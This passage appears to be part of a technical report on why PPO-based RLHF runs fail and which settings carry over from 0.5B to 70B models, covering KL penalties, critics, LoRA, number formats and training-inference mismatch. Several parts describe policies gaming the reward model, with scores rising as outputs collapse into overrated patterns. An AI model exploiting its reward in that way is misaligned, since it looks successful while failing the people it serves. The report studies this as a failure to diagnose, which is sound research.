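Reward can also rise smoothly without the responses improving. In Zheng and colleagues' 7B runs, ordinary PPO raised the reward and the training loss converged, but human and GPT-4 judges did not find the responses better. KL divergence, response length and perplexity were better warning signs. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a low value means the text is predictable to the model. When the policy collapsed, it wrote longer responses with lower perplexity because it had settled into a few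 patterns that the reward model overrated.

Responses can also become shorter. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a 3B model whose responses suddenly shortened when it collapsed, because it refused to answer or stopped mid-sentence. But responses can also shorten while training is going well. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5B model on mathematics with a verifiable reward, and its average response shrank from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 in the first 1,000 steps. Accuracy rose throughout, and entropy mostly stayed between 1.0 and 1.6. A change in length is therefore a reason to read some responses before deciding whether anything is wrong.

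### How settings cause a collapse

Reward scale affects stability mainly by changing the relative weight of the KL penalty. Larger scores also give the critic larger numbers to predict, but many PPO programs rescale each batch's advantages to a standard deviation of 1, which keeps larger scores from enlarging the policy's updates. Zheng and colleagues found that dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference. Subtracting the mean as well, then clipping extreme values, stabilized training, although even a tight clip seemed only to delay the drift towards repetitive patterns. Looser clipping led to higher rewards late in training, but they warn that this is not evidence of better responses.

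Lin and colleagues tested the KL coefficient in more than 20 runs. Between 0.3 and 0.05, a smaller coefficient gave a higher final reward. Below 0.05, the policy collapsed before reaching its best reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. The mathematics of the penalty suggests why there is so little protection at small values. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

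At $\beta = 0.05$, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability at the optimum by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. That optimum is so far from the reference model that a run stops or collapses long before reaching it. In practice, a small coefficient mostly slows the policy's drift away from the reference model. Zheng and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.05 critical for long runs, whereas Bai and colleagues had seen little effect from 0.001.

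A learning rate that is too high can push importance ratios past the clip range within a few updates, and clipping doesn't bring them back into range. Zheng and colleagues found that changing the clip range had little effect and, unlike the KL penalty, did not stabilize training. Lin and colleagues settled on a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for training all the weights of their 3B model, as the best balance between progress and stability.

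Training can become unstable when the batch is too small or too large. Lin and colleagues found it unstable with batches of 128 and of 2,048, and chose 512. A batch of 128 has about twice the sampling noise of one of 512. They don't explain the instability at 2,048, but a likely cause is stale data. If the mini-batch size stays fixed, a batch four times as large means four times as many updates before the policy generates new responses.

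The critic often fails just before the policy does, or at the same time. Lin and colleagues saw the critic's loss rise sharply around each collapse, and tried raising, lowering and varying its learning rate without much success. They then restarted from a checkpoint saved three iterations before the collapse, with a new critic that trained alone for one iteration. The policy still tended to collapse 10 to 20 iterations later, but it reached a much higher reward first. This suggests accumulated error in the critic was part of the problem, although going back to an earlier policy may also have helped.

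A poor starting critic did less damage in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. They started the critic from either the reward model or the SFT model, and the choice affected only early training, with both versions converging to similar results. They still recommend training the critic alone until its predictions are accurate, instead of using the usual learning rate warmup.

### Fifteen PPO runs on very small models

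Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) come closest to a survey of PPO failures near 0.5B in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*. They ran SFT, reward modelling and PPO on five models, from 70 million to 410 million parameters, separately for children's stories (TinyStories), news articles (CNN/DailyMail) and Wikipedia articles (Wikitext-103), giving fifteen configurations. All used LoRA, with a higher rank for larger models and otherwise the same settings. PPO ran for 250 steps of 32 responses, or 8,000 in total, less than 1% of the number in the summarization runs of Huang and colleagues.

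Three failures recurred. In some versions of the software, loading the SFT adapter into the PPO trainer silently froze its weights. The trainer still generated responses and computed losses, but the policy stayed identical to the SFT model. Haque and colleagues fixed this by merging the adapter into the base weights and attaching a new, trainable one. The merged model also served as the reference model, so PPO began at a KL divergence of zero.

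A team can test for this failure after one update. One of the two matrices in a new LoRA adapter usually starts at zero, and the first update changes only that one, so the test must check whether that matrix changed.

Importance ratios also overflowed when Haque and colleagues used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. In models below 200 million parameters, ratios exceeded a million in the first few steps. Clipping doesn't limit such a ratio when the token's advantage is negative, so a single token can dominate the update. Switching every PPO calculation to 32-bit numbers fixed the problem.

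They attribute the overflow to subtracting two nearly equal log-probabilities, but rounding at that step seems too small to explain it. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding two log-probabilities of that size can change the probability ratio by about 6%. A ratio of a million requires the log-probabilities to differ by 13.8. Larger errors inside the network, or real changes in the policy, probably contributed.

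The third failure was a collapse into incoherent text when a few extreme rewards produced very large advantages. The fix had three parts:

- The program rescaled each batch of rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and clipped them at ±3.
- It skipped any mini-batch with an average importance ratio above 5.
- It saved the trainable weights before every update and restored them if any became infinite or undefined.

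These safeguards have gaps. Restoring weights only after a numerical error would not have caught the 3B collapse that Lin and colleagues describe, in which all values stayed finite but the model stopped answering. Rescaling also amplifies the reward signal even when it is mostly noise. A run that skips most of its mini-batches will look stable because it is hardly training, so the log should include the number of skips.

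An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, covered only the 70M model on TinyStories. With the frozen adapter, the reward did not change. With the adapter unfrozen by hand and no reference model, training crashed in the first mini-batch. With all the fixes, training completed 250 steps, but the reward fell by 0.075, well within noise. The fixes made training stable in this configuration, but the resulting policy was no better than one that never trained. The crashed version lacked several safeguards, so the ablation doesn't show which ones were necessary.

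### Does low perplexity predict a gain?

The table gives each SFT model's perplexity, followed by the change in average reward after PPO. Haque and colleagues tested each configuration on 200 held-out prompts, and an asterisk marks the changes they found statistically significant. Each configuration had its own reward scale, so the sizes of the changes can't be compared across configurations.

| Model | TinyStories | CNN/DailyMail | Wikitext-103 |
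|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 51.4; −0.08 | 70.3; −0.19 | 115.1; −0.06 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 7.0; +0.23 | 18.8; −0.19 | 24.4; +0.02 |
| Pythia-160M | 13.5; +0.24 | 29.4; −0.20 | 53.5; +0.04 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 5.3; +0.72* | 12.7; 0.00 | 16.7; +0.27* |
| Pythia-410M | 6.5; +1.36* | 16.2; −0.26 | 25.4; −1.04* |

Three configurations improved significantly and one got significantly worse. With fifteen tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce 0.75 significant results on average. After a standard correction for multiple testing, the smallest gain, for SmolLM2-360M on Wikitext-103, would no longer be significant, but the other three results would remain so.

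Haque and colleagues propose that PPO helps a small model only if its SFT perplexity is below 20 and its reward model separates good responses from bad ones. Eight configurations had a perplexity below 20, but only three of them gained significantly. On news articles, three models met the threshold and none improved, so low perplexity was clearly not sufficient. The reward model condition could account for these failures, but it has no threshold, so any failure can be attributed to the reward model after the fact.

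The evidence that low perplexity is necessary is also weak. All three gains came from the eight configurations with low perplexity, but this would happen by chance 12% of the time if the gains were spread at random across the fifteen configurations. All three also came from the two largest models, which would happen by chance only 4% of the time. Haque and colleagues argue that fluency matters more than parameter count, but model size explains their results at least as well.

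A perplexity threshold of 20 would be hard to reuse with a different tokenizer or dataset, because perplexity depends on how the tokenizer divides text and how predictable the text is. A mediocre model of children's stories can have lower perplexity than a good model of encyclopaedia articles. Haque and colleagues restrict the rule to the corpora and model sizes they tested.

The gains are also hard to interpret, because the reward model used to train each policy also scored it. Even the published win rates are estimates from those scores. The reward model was trained on synthetic preferences, in which the worse text was a passage cut off halfway, a passage with its sentences shuffled, or a continuation taken from another example. A policy could raise its score by finishing its sentences and staying on topic, whether or not people would like the result. For SmolLM2-360M on Wikitext-103, the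 reward rose while word overlap with the reference text fell by about a third. The policy may have improved in ways that overlap doesn't measure, or it may have started to exploit the reward model.

The KL and clipping settings are also doubtful. The paper describes its KL target as 6 nats per token, which would allow 300 nats over 50 tokens, but the two 1B summarization policies that stopped writing spaces had reached only about 50 and 85 nats. The paper also defines the importance ratio relative to the SFT model rather than the policy that wrote the responses. If the code does the same, clipping limits how far each token's probability can move during the whole run rather than within one batch, which could explain why so many policies barely changed.

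### Which failures are specific to small models

None of the three failures is clearly limited to small models. A frozen adapter is a software fault that can occur at any size. Haque and colleagues note that larger models can avoid it by re-enabling the adapter's gradients after loading. Reward-driven collapse also occurred in Lin and colleagues' 3B runs and Zheng and colleagues' 7B runs.

Haque and colleagues saw the numerical overflow only below 200 million parameters, so a 0.5B pipeline may never encounter it. But low precision can harm large runs in another way, when the generating and training software compute different probabilities for the same tokens. The remedy, 32-bit numbers, is also harder to accommodate as models grow, because it doubles the memory that the four models need, to 1,120 GB at 70B.

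### PPO settings from 0.5B to 70B

| Study | Policy | Learning rate | Responses per batch | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues | 70M to 410M, LoRA | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 32 | Adjusted during training |
| Lin and colleagues | 3B | $10^{-6}$ | 512 | 0.05 or higher |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7B | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 128 | 0.05 |
| *Llama 2* | 7B and 13B | $10^{-6}$ | 512 | 0.01 |
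| *Llama 2* | 34B and 70B | $10^{-6}$ | 512 | 0.005 |

All of these runs used a learned reward model. The learning rates for training all the weights differ by only a factor of two between 3B and 70B, which is encouraging. However, teams often copy settings from earlier work, so similar values aren't proof that those values are best. *Llama 2* shows that one learning rate can work from 7B to 70B, but it doesn't compare alternatives at each size, so a different rate might have worked better at 70B.

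KL coefficients vary much more. *Llama 2* used 0.005 for its largest models, while the 3B policy of Lin and colleagues collapsed at values below 0.05. The two coefficients can't be compared directly, because the reward models had different scales and *Llama 2* standardized its scores first. Rescaling rewards to a standard deviation of 1 at both model sizes removes one reason for the coefficients to differ. The best coefficient may still change with size, because the larger reward model may stay accurate as the policy moves further from the reference model.

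*Open-Reasoner-Zero* covers the widest range of model sizes, with PPO runs from 0.5B to 32B in which both accuracy and response length grew. This is good evidence that one PPO design can remain stable over a 64-fold range. But it used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, and omitting that penalty is much riskier with a learned reward.

Evidence from other algorithms is mixed. He et al. trained two 1.5B models with identical GRPO settings, one for 4,380 steps and the other for 3,440, and both improved without interruption. One model started at 38% average accuracy and the other at 57%, so the settings worked from quite different starting points. But the models were the same size, so the result isn't evidence that settings transfer across sizes. The best DPO settings that Mahadik et al. found at 1.7B did not carry over to 4B.

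### Critic failure in long responses

PPO can fail on a large run because the responses are longer, even if model size makes no difference. With a GAE factor of $\lambda$, a token's advantage estimate weights the TD error $k$ tokens later by $\lambda^k$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward of a 53-token summary reaches the first token with a weight of about 7%. In a 500-token response, the weight is below one in a hundred billion. The advantage estimates for early tokens then depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions, so errors in those predictions distort the policy's updates.

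Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, using long mathematical reasoning with verifiable rewards. They traced the collapse to the decay of the reward signal and to a critic that starts out biased. A critic copied from a reward model estimates the value of partial responses poorly at first, because the reward model was trained to score only complete ones. They fixed these problems by training the critic before PPO and using different values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. The critic's training targets use $\lambda = 1$, so the final reward reaches every token undiminished, while the policy uses a lower value to reduce noise.

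This helps reconcile their results with those of Zheng and colleagues, who found that the starting critic hardly mattered in ordinary dialogue. When responses are short, the real reward corrects a bad critic quickly. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* avoided the decay by using $\lambda = 1$ throughout. This adds noise, which that project could offset by sampling many responses to each prompt.

A 0.5B run that writes 50-token summaries is therefore weak evidence about whether the critic will work on 2,000-token answers. The team can test this with little compute by running the small model on prompts that need long responses and plotting the critic's explained variance separately for early and late tokens.

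### Can a small model predict the learning rate?

Maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of rules meant to keep the best learning rate constant as a network becomes wider. Width is the number of values a layer processes for each token. Wider layers add up more terms, so the same change to each weight can produce a larger change in the output. With the Adam optimizer, the rule for hidden layers is

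$$\eta_{\text{wide}} = \frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{m}$$

where $m$ is the factor by which the width grows. Going from a width of 1,024 to 8,192 divides the learning rate by eight. The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, keeps its original rate. The team tunes $\eta_{\text{base}}$ once on the small model.

Recent pretraining experiments support using μP more than they support the theory behind it. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate μP from the standard method. Nearly all the benefit came from μP's higher learning rate for the embedding layer. Under the standard method, that layer learned too slowly and made training unstable. Raising its learning rate alone made hyperparameters transfer almost as well as under μP.

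Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, questioned the rule for hidden layers too. Its derivation assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than the existing weights do, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. They found that in Llama-style models this factor started out as predicted but soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, kept updates comparable across widths, but only when the shrinkage per step was the same at every width. They conclude that μP mainly acts as a gentler start to training, and that a longer warm-up can largely replace it.

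Another approach is to find the best learning rate at several small sizes and extend the trend. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, did this with models of 22M to 707M parameters. The usual straight line on a logarithmic plot predicted rates that were too low for the largest model. At the rate predicted from trial runs on smaller models that used 21% of the target run's compute, the target run would have needed about 8% more training to reach the best loss.

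Extrapolating the effective learning rate, which measures how far each update turns the weights relative to their size, reduced the extra cost to 2.2%. Using short runs of the full-sized model instead of smaller models reduced it further, to 1.3%.

Unlike these experiments, PPO starts from trained weights, so the early phase in which μP's assumptions hold is already over. Dividing the learning rate by the width may therefore be unnecessary. *Llama 2* used the same rate for its 7B and 70B models, although the 70B model is twice as wide. Weight decay also has almost no effect in PPO. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a weight decay of 0.1, it shrinks the weights by only 0.1% in 10,000 steps. At a pretraining rate of $10^{-3}$, it would shrink them by 63% in the same number of steps if no updates opposed it.

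In pretraining, a learning rate that is somewhat too low wastes compute, whereas in PPO a rate that is too high can destroy the policy, and the training data change with the policy's behaviour. The relative update, $\|\Delta W\|/\|W\|$, is a more useful quantity to compare between the two runs. It is the size of one update divided by the size of the weights. For weights of typical size 0.02, an Adam step at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ changes each by roughly 0.005%. If this figure is several times larger in the 70B model at the same learning rate, the team has a reason to start lower. Short trials at the target size are still necessary, because no published study has tested this measure for transferring PPO settings.

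### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning changes the best learning rate more than model size does. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. In the paper's reinforcement-learning experiments, which used verifiable mathematical rewards, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Schulman and colleagues' explanation is that a single score per response gives the model far less information than a supervised example, which provides some at every token, so a small adapter can store it.

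A team that trains all the weights at 0.5B with a rate of $10^{-6}$ and then uses LoRA at 70B should therefore begin its search near $10^{-5}$. Keeping the old rate would probably give a very stable run with little improvement, while using a LoRA rate for full training could cause a collapse. Lin and colleagues also found that LoRA could reach a higher reward than full training in their 3B PPO runs, because the fully trained models collapsed before reaching their best. A stable LoRA run at 0.5B is thus weak evidence that a full run will be stable at 70B.

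### What to test again

| Setting | Evidence that it carries over | What to test on the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Clip range | Good: 0.2 worked from below 0.5B to 70B, and changing it had little effect at 7B | Clipped fraction in the first few batches |
| Learning rate, same training method | Moderate: similar values worked from 3B to 70B, but few studies compared alternatives | Two or three rates in short runs, with the relative update logged |
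| Learning rate, after switching to or from LoRA | None for copying the value; a factor of about ten is a starting point | A new search, including a check that the policy changes |
| Batch size | Weak: *Llama 2* used 512 at every size, but both larger and smaller batches failed at 3B | Gradient noise, and the number of updates per batch |
| KL coefficient | Weak: *Llama 2* halved it for its larger models | Reward spread first, then KL divergence at two or three coefficients |
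| Reward rescaling and clipping | Moderate as a safeguard; some small runs may need it only because of a poor reward model | A short run without it, judged independently |
| GAE factor and critic start | Depends on response length more than model size | Explained variance by token position, on responses of full length |
| Number format | Weak: overflow appeared only below 200M, but other precision errors can occur at any size | Importance ratios on the first pass, which should equal 1 |

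## Failures that come with distributed training and separate generation software

Even with well-chosen settings, a 70B run can fail because it uses different software from the 0.5B run. The main reason for the change is memory. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023), a paper on an open-source RLHF library, recommended plain PyTorch for a single GPU, DeepSpeed for models of up to 20B on one machine, and GPT-NeoX or NeMo-Megatron for models of up to 70B on several machines. A team that followed this advice would debug one training program at 0.5B and then use a different one at 70B.

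### How much memory the four models need

With the Adam optimizer, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. If the policy, critic, reference model and reward model each have $N$ parameters, the total is

$$2 \times 16N + 2 \times 2N = 36N \text{ bytes}$$

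| | 0.5B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and critic, trained | 16 GB | 2,240 GB |
| Reference model and reward model, frozen | 2 GB | 280 GB |
| Total | 18 GB | 2,520 GB |

The large pipeline therefore needs at least 32 GPUs with 80 GB each. Neither total includes activations (intermediate results stored during training) or the cache that speeds up generation.

A 70B model doesn't fit on a single GPU during training, so the software shards it, giving each GPU part of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. Havrilla and colleagues report that generating responses can take up to ten times as long as a forward and backward pass, so large runs usually generate with a separate, faster engine such as vLLM or SGLang. After each update, the trainer has to copy the new weights to this engine. Many systems also let the engine keep generating during updates to avoid idle GPUs, so some responses come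 from outdated weights.

NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by RLHF* is a guide to software that trained a 70B model using PPO and a learned reward model. In the software's most optimized setup, the policy and reference model share one job, the critic and reward model share another, and the two jobs communicate over a network. Training can assign different layers to different GPUs, but generation splits every layer across GPUs, so the software rearranges the weights between the two stages. In speed tests with a 70B policy and a 70B reward model, the smallest configuration used 12 machines, or 96 GPUs if each machine had eight, as in the guide's example scripts.

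### Errors that each component permits

| Component | Possible error | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sharding | The program averages the loss on each GPU and then across GPUs, so tokens count unequally | Compute the loss and gradient size for one saved batch on one GPU and on several |
| Separate generation engine | The trainer receives different tokens or the wrong probabilities | Compare token numbers exactly, then compare both programs' probabilities |
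| Reward model on another server | Padding or truncation moves the score to the wrong token | Score saved responses directly and through the server |
| Weight synchronization | Some layers keep their old weights | Change every layer in the trainer, synchronize, and compare probabilities on a fixed text |
| Generation during updates | The trainer treats old responses as fresh ones | Store the weight version with every response, then delay synchronization on purpose |
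| Time limits on generation | Training leaves out slow responses, which tend to be long | Compare the lengths of all responses started with those used |

The sharding error is easy to miss because the loss still looks normal. It occurs when each GPU averages the loss over its own response tokens and the program then averages those results across GPUs. If one GPU has 100 response tokens and another has 900, each token on the first gets nine times the weight of a token on the second. A program that runs on one GPU never takes the second average, so testing on one GPU won't reveal the error.

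Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe two errors in what the generation engine sends to the trainer. The first is sending text instead of token IDs. The policy might sample "un" and "happy" as two tokens, and the trainer might then encode "unhappy" as one token that the policy never sampled. The second is reporting token probabilities from before top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens. If those tokens have a total probability of 0.9, a token with an original probability of 0.45 has a 0.5 chance of being drawn, so an engine that reports 0.45 gives the trainer the wrong figure.

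The synchronization test needs a large, deliberate change to the weights because an ordinary PPO update is too small to reveal a missed layer. A 0.5B model suits all six tests because each takes minutes and the team can shard the model across several GPUs with the production software, even though it doesn't need them.

### Training-inference mismatch and off-policy drift

Some disagreement remains even when all of this code is correct. For a single token, this training-inference mismatch is the difference between the two programs' log-probabilities:

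$$\delta_t = \log \pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here "old" means the weights that generated the response. Ordinary off-policy drift has a different cause, which is that the trainer has updated the weights since then. Li and colleagues show that the total difference splits exactly into the two:

$$\log\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

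Suppose the engine gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer, with the same weights, gives it 0.52. After some updates, the trainer gives it 0.60. The mismatch is log(0.52/0.50), or 0.04 nats, and the drift is log(0.60/0.52), or 0.14 nats. Li and colleagues use "training-inference mismatch" for the sum of the two, so their figures for the total aren't comparable with those from studies that use the term for the first alone.

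The first-pass test, in which every importance ratio should equal 1, can miss a mismatch between the generation engine and the trainer. Many programs recompute the old probabilities with the trainer instead of using the engine's. Both halves of the ratio then come from the same software, so the ratio is 1 however large the mismatch is. To detect the mismatch, the test has to divide by the probabilities that the engine recorded when it sampled the tokens.

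The average mismatch per token is small. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured 0.0008 nats for standard vLLM, in an experiment on distillation rather than RLHF. At that rate, though, the training and generation programs would differ by 0.04 nats over a 53-token summary and 6.4 nats over an 8,000-token math solution.

### Why identical weights give different probabilities

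Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. BF16 (bfloat16), which most language models train in, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If a program rounds every step to BF16, adding 1 to 256 and then adding another 1 gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. Real programs often keep intermediate sums in a more precise format, which makes such errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

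Generation engines and trainers use different kernels (the small programs that do arithmetic on a GPU), which add numbers in different orders. The order can also change with batch size, because a kernel may divide its work differently for 4 requests than for 400. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on how many requests the engine is processing. A team that tests its engine with one prompt at a time won't see this variation.

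Most differences between the generation engine's and the trainer's probabilities are tiny, but a few change the most likely next token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B's answer to a competition problem. After "The problem states", the engine's most likely continuation was "that", while the trainer, using the same weights, gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break.

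### What happened when researchers removed only the mismatch

The same paper introduces VeXact, a generation engine whose token probabilities match the trainer's exactly. It shares the trainer's model code and kernels, and adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Comparing it with vLLM shows how much harm the mismatch does by itself.

The first comparison used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method without clipping, with one update per batch to rule out drift from repeated updates on the same data. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model, on a verifiable reward. With vLLM, the training reward reached 0.574, began to fall after step 280, and ended at 0.255. With VeXact, it rose to 0.753. Scores on AIME 2024, a held-out mathematics competition test, fell from 0.293 to 0.067 with vLLM and reached 0.534 with VeXact. A dense 1.7B model also became unstable with vLLM but not with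 VeXact.

A second set of experiments trained the 1.7B model with GRPO, making several updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed old probabilities, it dropped from 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. Replacing the recomputed probabilities with those vLLM had recorded prevented the final collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The MoE comparison used a single random seed, whereas the GRPO result held with three seeds, a second dataset and a small Llama model.

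The usual monitoring metric, the estimated KL divergence between the current and old policies, did not reveal the problem. In the run with recomputed probabilities, it stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. This estimate compares two sets of probabilities from the trainer, so it can't detect a disagreement with the generation engine. (It is also different from the KL divergence from the reference model, which RLHF penalizes.) The mismatch was still distorting the updates, more for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive ones.

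The average and largest values of $\delta_t$ in each batch are a more useful signal. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) found that the mismatch consistently grew before runs collapsed and stayed bounded in stable runs.

### Exposing the failure with a small model

These collapses happened in 1.7B and 30B models, so the failure depends on the software, not size alone. Qi and colleagues saw similar collapses in BF16 with 1.5B and 3B models. A small model can therefore expose the problem, provided it runs on the production engine and trainer.

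The evidence from a model closest in size to 0.5B comes from Li and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles while the generation engine used 8-bit numbers. After 40 steps without correction, test accuracy was 26.4%, compared with 46.5% with a 16-bit engine. A team that plans to use 8-bit generation at 70B could quickly run a similar comparison on its 0.5B model.

A short test of 16-bit generation may not be enough. The 3B model became unstable after about 150 steps, a 1.5B LoRA run collapsed after about 600, and the 30B MoE run was still improving at step 280. The test run should therefore last several hundred steps. It should match the large run in response length, number of simultaneous requests, and how each layer is split across GPUs, since the split also changes the order of addition.

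Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics or puzzles with verifiable rewards. Mismatch arises before the reward enters the calculation, so a learned reward model doesn't prevent it. But the effect on ordinary RLHF may be smaller because responses are usually shorter. Responses in NVIDIA's 70B speed tests were about 320 to 350 tokens long, so a mismatch of 0.0008 nats per token would add up to less than 0.3 nats per response. A KL penalty may also limit the damage, but no study described here compared a zero-mismatch engine with an ordinary one in PPO with a learned reward model.

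### Responses from outdated weights

Unlike mismatch, drift compounds. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the mismatch from 8-bit generation stayed near 0.02 nats per token throughout training. When the engine instead kept its initial weights for all 40 steps, the drift grew a hundredfold. Biased updates moved the policy further from the engine's weights, which made the next updates more biased.

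The table shows Qwen3-0.6B's test accuracy after 40 steps. It was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training on fresh 16-bit samples.

| Correction | 8-bit engine | Engine with outdated weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Importance sampling and score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

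Importance sampling multiplies each token's update by the trainer's probability divided by the engine's, a ratio that was capped at 2. Score centering subtracts the average update that the engine's token probabilities would produce at that point in the text. This average should be zero, but a mismatch between the trainer's and engine's probabilities makes it nonzero. Score centering was the best correction for the 8-bit engine but did poorly with outdated weights, so choosing a correction requires knowing the cause of the mismatch.

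PPO failed with outdated weights because the code took its "old" probabilities from the trainer just before each batch, a choice that is easy to overlook. The importance ratio therefore left out all the drift since the engine's last synchronization, so clipping couldn't limit that drift. When Li and colleagues took the old probabilities from the weights the engine was using and added score centering, accuracy was 31.7%.

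They also give a rule for when to synchronize. If $\rho$ is the ratio due to drift, the effective sample size, as a fraction of the batch, is

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]}$$

This value is 1 when every ratio is 1, and falls as the ratios spread out. If half the tokens have a ratio of 0.1 and half have 1.9, it is 0.55. For Qwen3-1.7B with importance sampling, the value fell below 0.5 at step 11, and from then on the policy moved away from the one that fresh samples would have produced. Synchronizing whenever the value fell below 0.5 prevented collapse.

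This rule is more likely than a fixed number of steps to carry over to a larger model. The 1.7B policy moved further per step than the 0.6B one, so a schedule that was safe for the smaller model could have been too slow for the larger. A higher learning rate also shortens the safe interval, because drift depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. But these runs were short, used one type of puzzle, and replaced Adam with a simpler optimizer, so the threshold of one half needs testing in other settings.

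### Remedies for mismatch

| Remedy | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 instead of BF16 | Both programs round less at each step | Numbers above about 65,000 overflow |
| Truncated importance sampling | Reweights each token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities, up to a limit | The limit introduces bias |
| Rejection sampling | Discards responses whose total mismatch is too large | Loses data, and the threshold is hard to choose |
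| Exact kernels | Both programs do the same arithmetic in the same order | Slower generation and more engineering |

FP16 is the simplest option to try. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of them for precision and three fewer for range. The next number after 1 is about 1.001 in FP16 and 1.008 in BF16. Because FP16 rounds very small gradients to zero, training software multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor. Standard libraries already include this step.

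Qi and colleagues tested FP16 on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5B model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should reach nearly 100% accuracy in training. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another, then collapsed. Adding truncated importance sampling raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but those runs also collapsed. Dropping whole responses with a high importance ratio kept training stable but slow, peaking at 95%. In FP16, a plain policy gradient with importance weights reached 99%. The mismatch between training and generation, measured over whole responses, was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

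FP16 also sped up learning in a 14B dense model and made a 30B MoE model more stable. Qi and colleagues caution that extremely large models might overflow FP16's range, and they did not test a 70B model. A 0.5B run in FP16 might not reveal that a 70B model would overflow.

Later evidence is less favourable to FP16. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained three MoE models on school mathematics and found that FP16 raised average accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.27 points over no correction, less than the variation between seeds. The two studies are compatible because Qi and colleagues combined FP16 with an importance-sampling correction in all their MoE runs, whereas Yu and colleagues tested FP16 alone. Yu and colleagues' uncorrected models also ended slightly better than they began, so there was no collapse for FP16 to prevent.

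Truncated importance sampling with a badly chosen limit can do more harm than the mismatch it is meant to fix. Yu and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen1.5-MoE from 28.9% before training to 31.4% with a limit of 2, but accuracy fell to 8.9% with a limit of 1.13. The lower limit mostly affected tokens for which the policy's predictions were uncertain, where a small numerical disagreement changes the ratio most.

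In the VeXact study, rejecting responses with a large total mismatch worked best when combined with token-level truncation, and the combination came close to the zero-mismatch result at 1.7B. Rejection worked better when it was based on the disagreement between the training and generation programs than when it was based on how far the policy had moved. The researchers could compare each version with VeXact, but a team without such a reference has to choose thresholds by trial and error.

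Corrections like these still optimize the policy as the trainer computes it, while users will get responses from the generation engine. Exact kernels avoid this problem because they make the two programs compute the same results. They may be too slow for an entire 70B run, but a team can use them on a small model as a diagnostic. If training fails with the production engine and succeeds with the exact one, the cause is the mismatch between the two programs, not the reward or the learning rate.

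### Expert routing in MoE models

Mismatch is larger in MoE models because a tiny numerical difference can send a token through different sub-networks, called experts. The router scores all the experts and keeps the top few, so if two are nearly tied for the last place, rounding can decide between them. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which documents a training system, describes how the update can then change the wrong expert. If the engine used experts 2 and 7 for a token and the trainer picks 2 and 5, the update changes expert 5, which had no part in producing the token, and leaves expert 7 unchanged.

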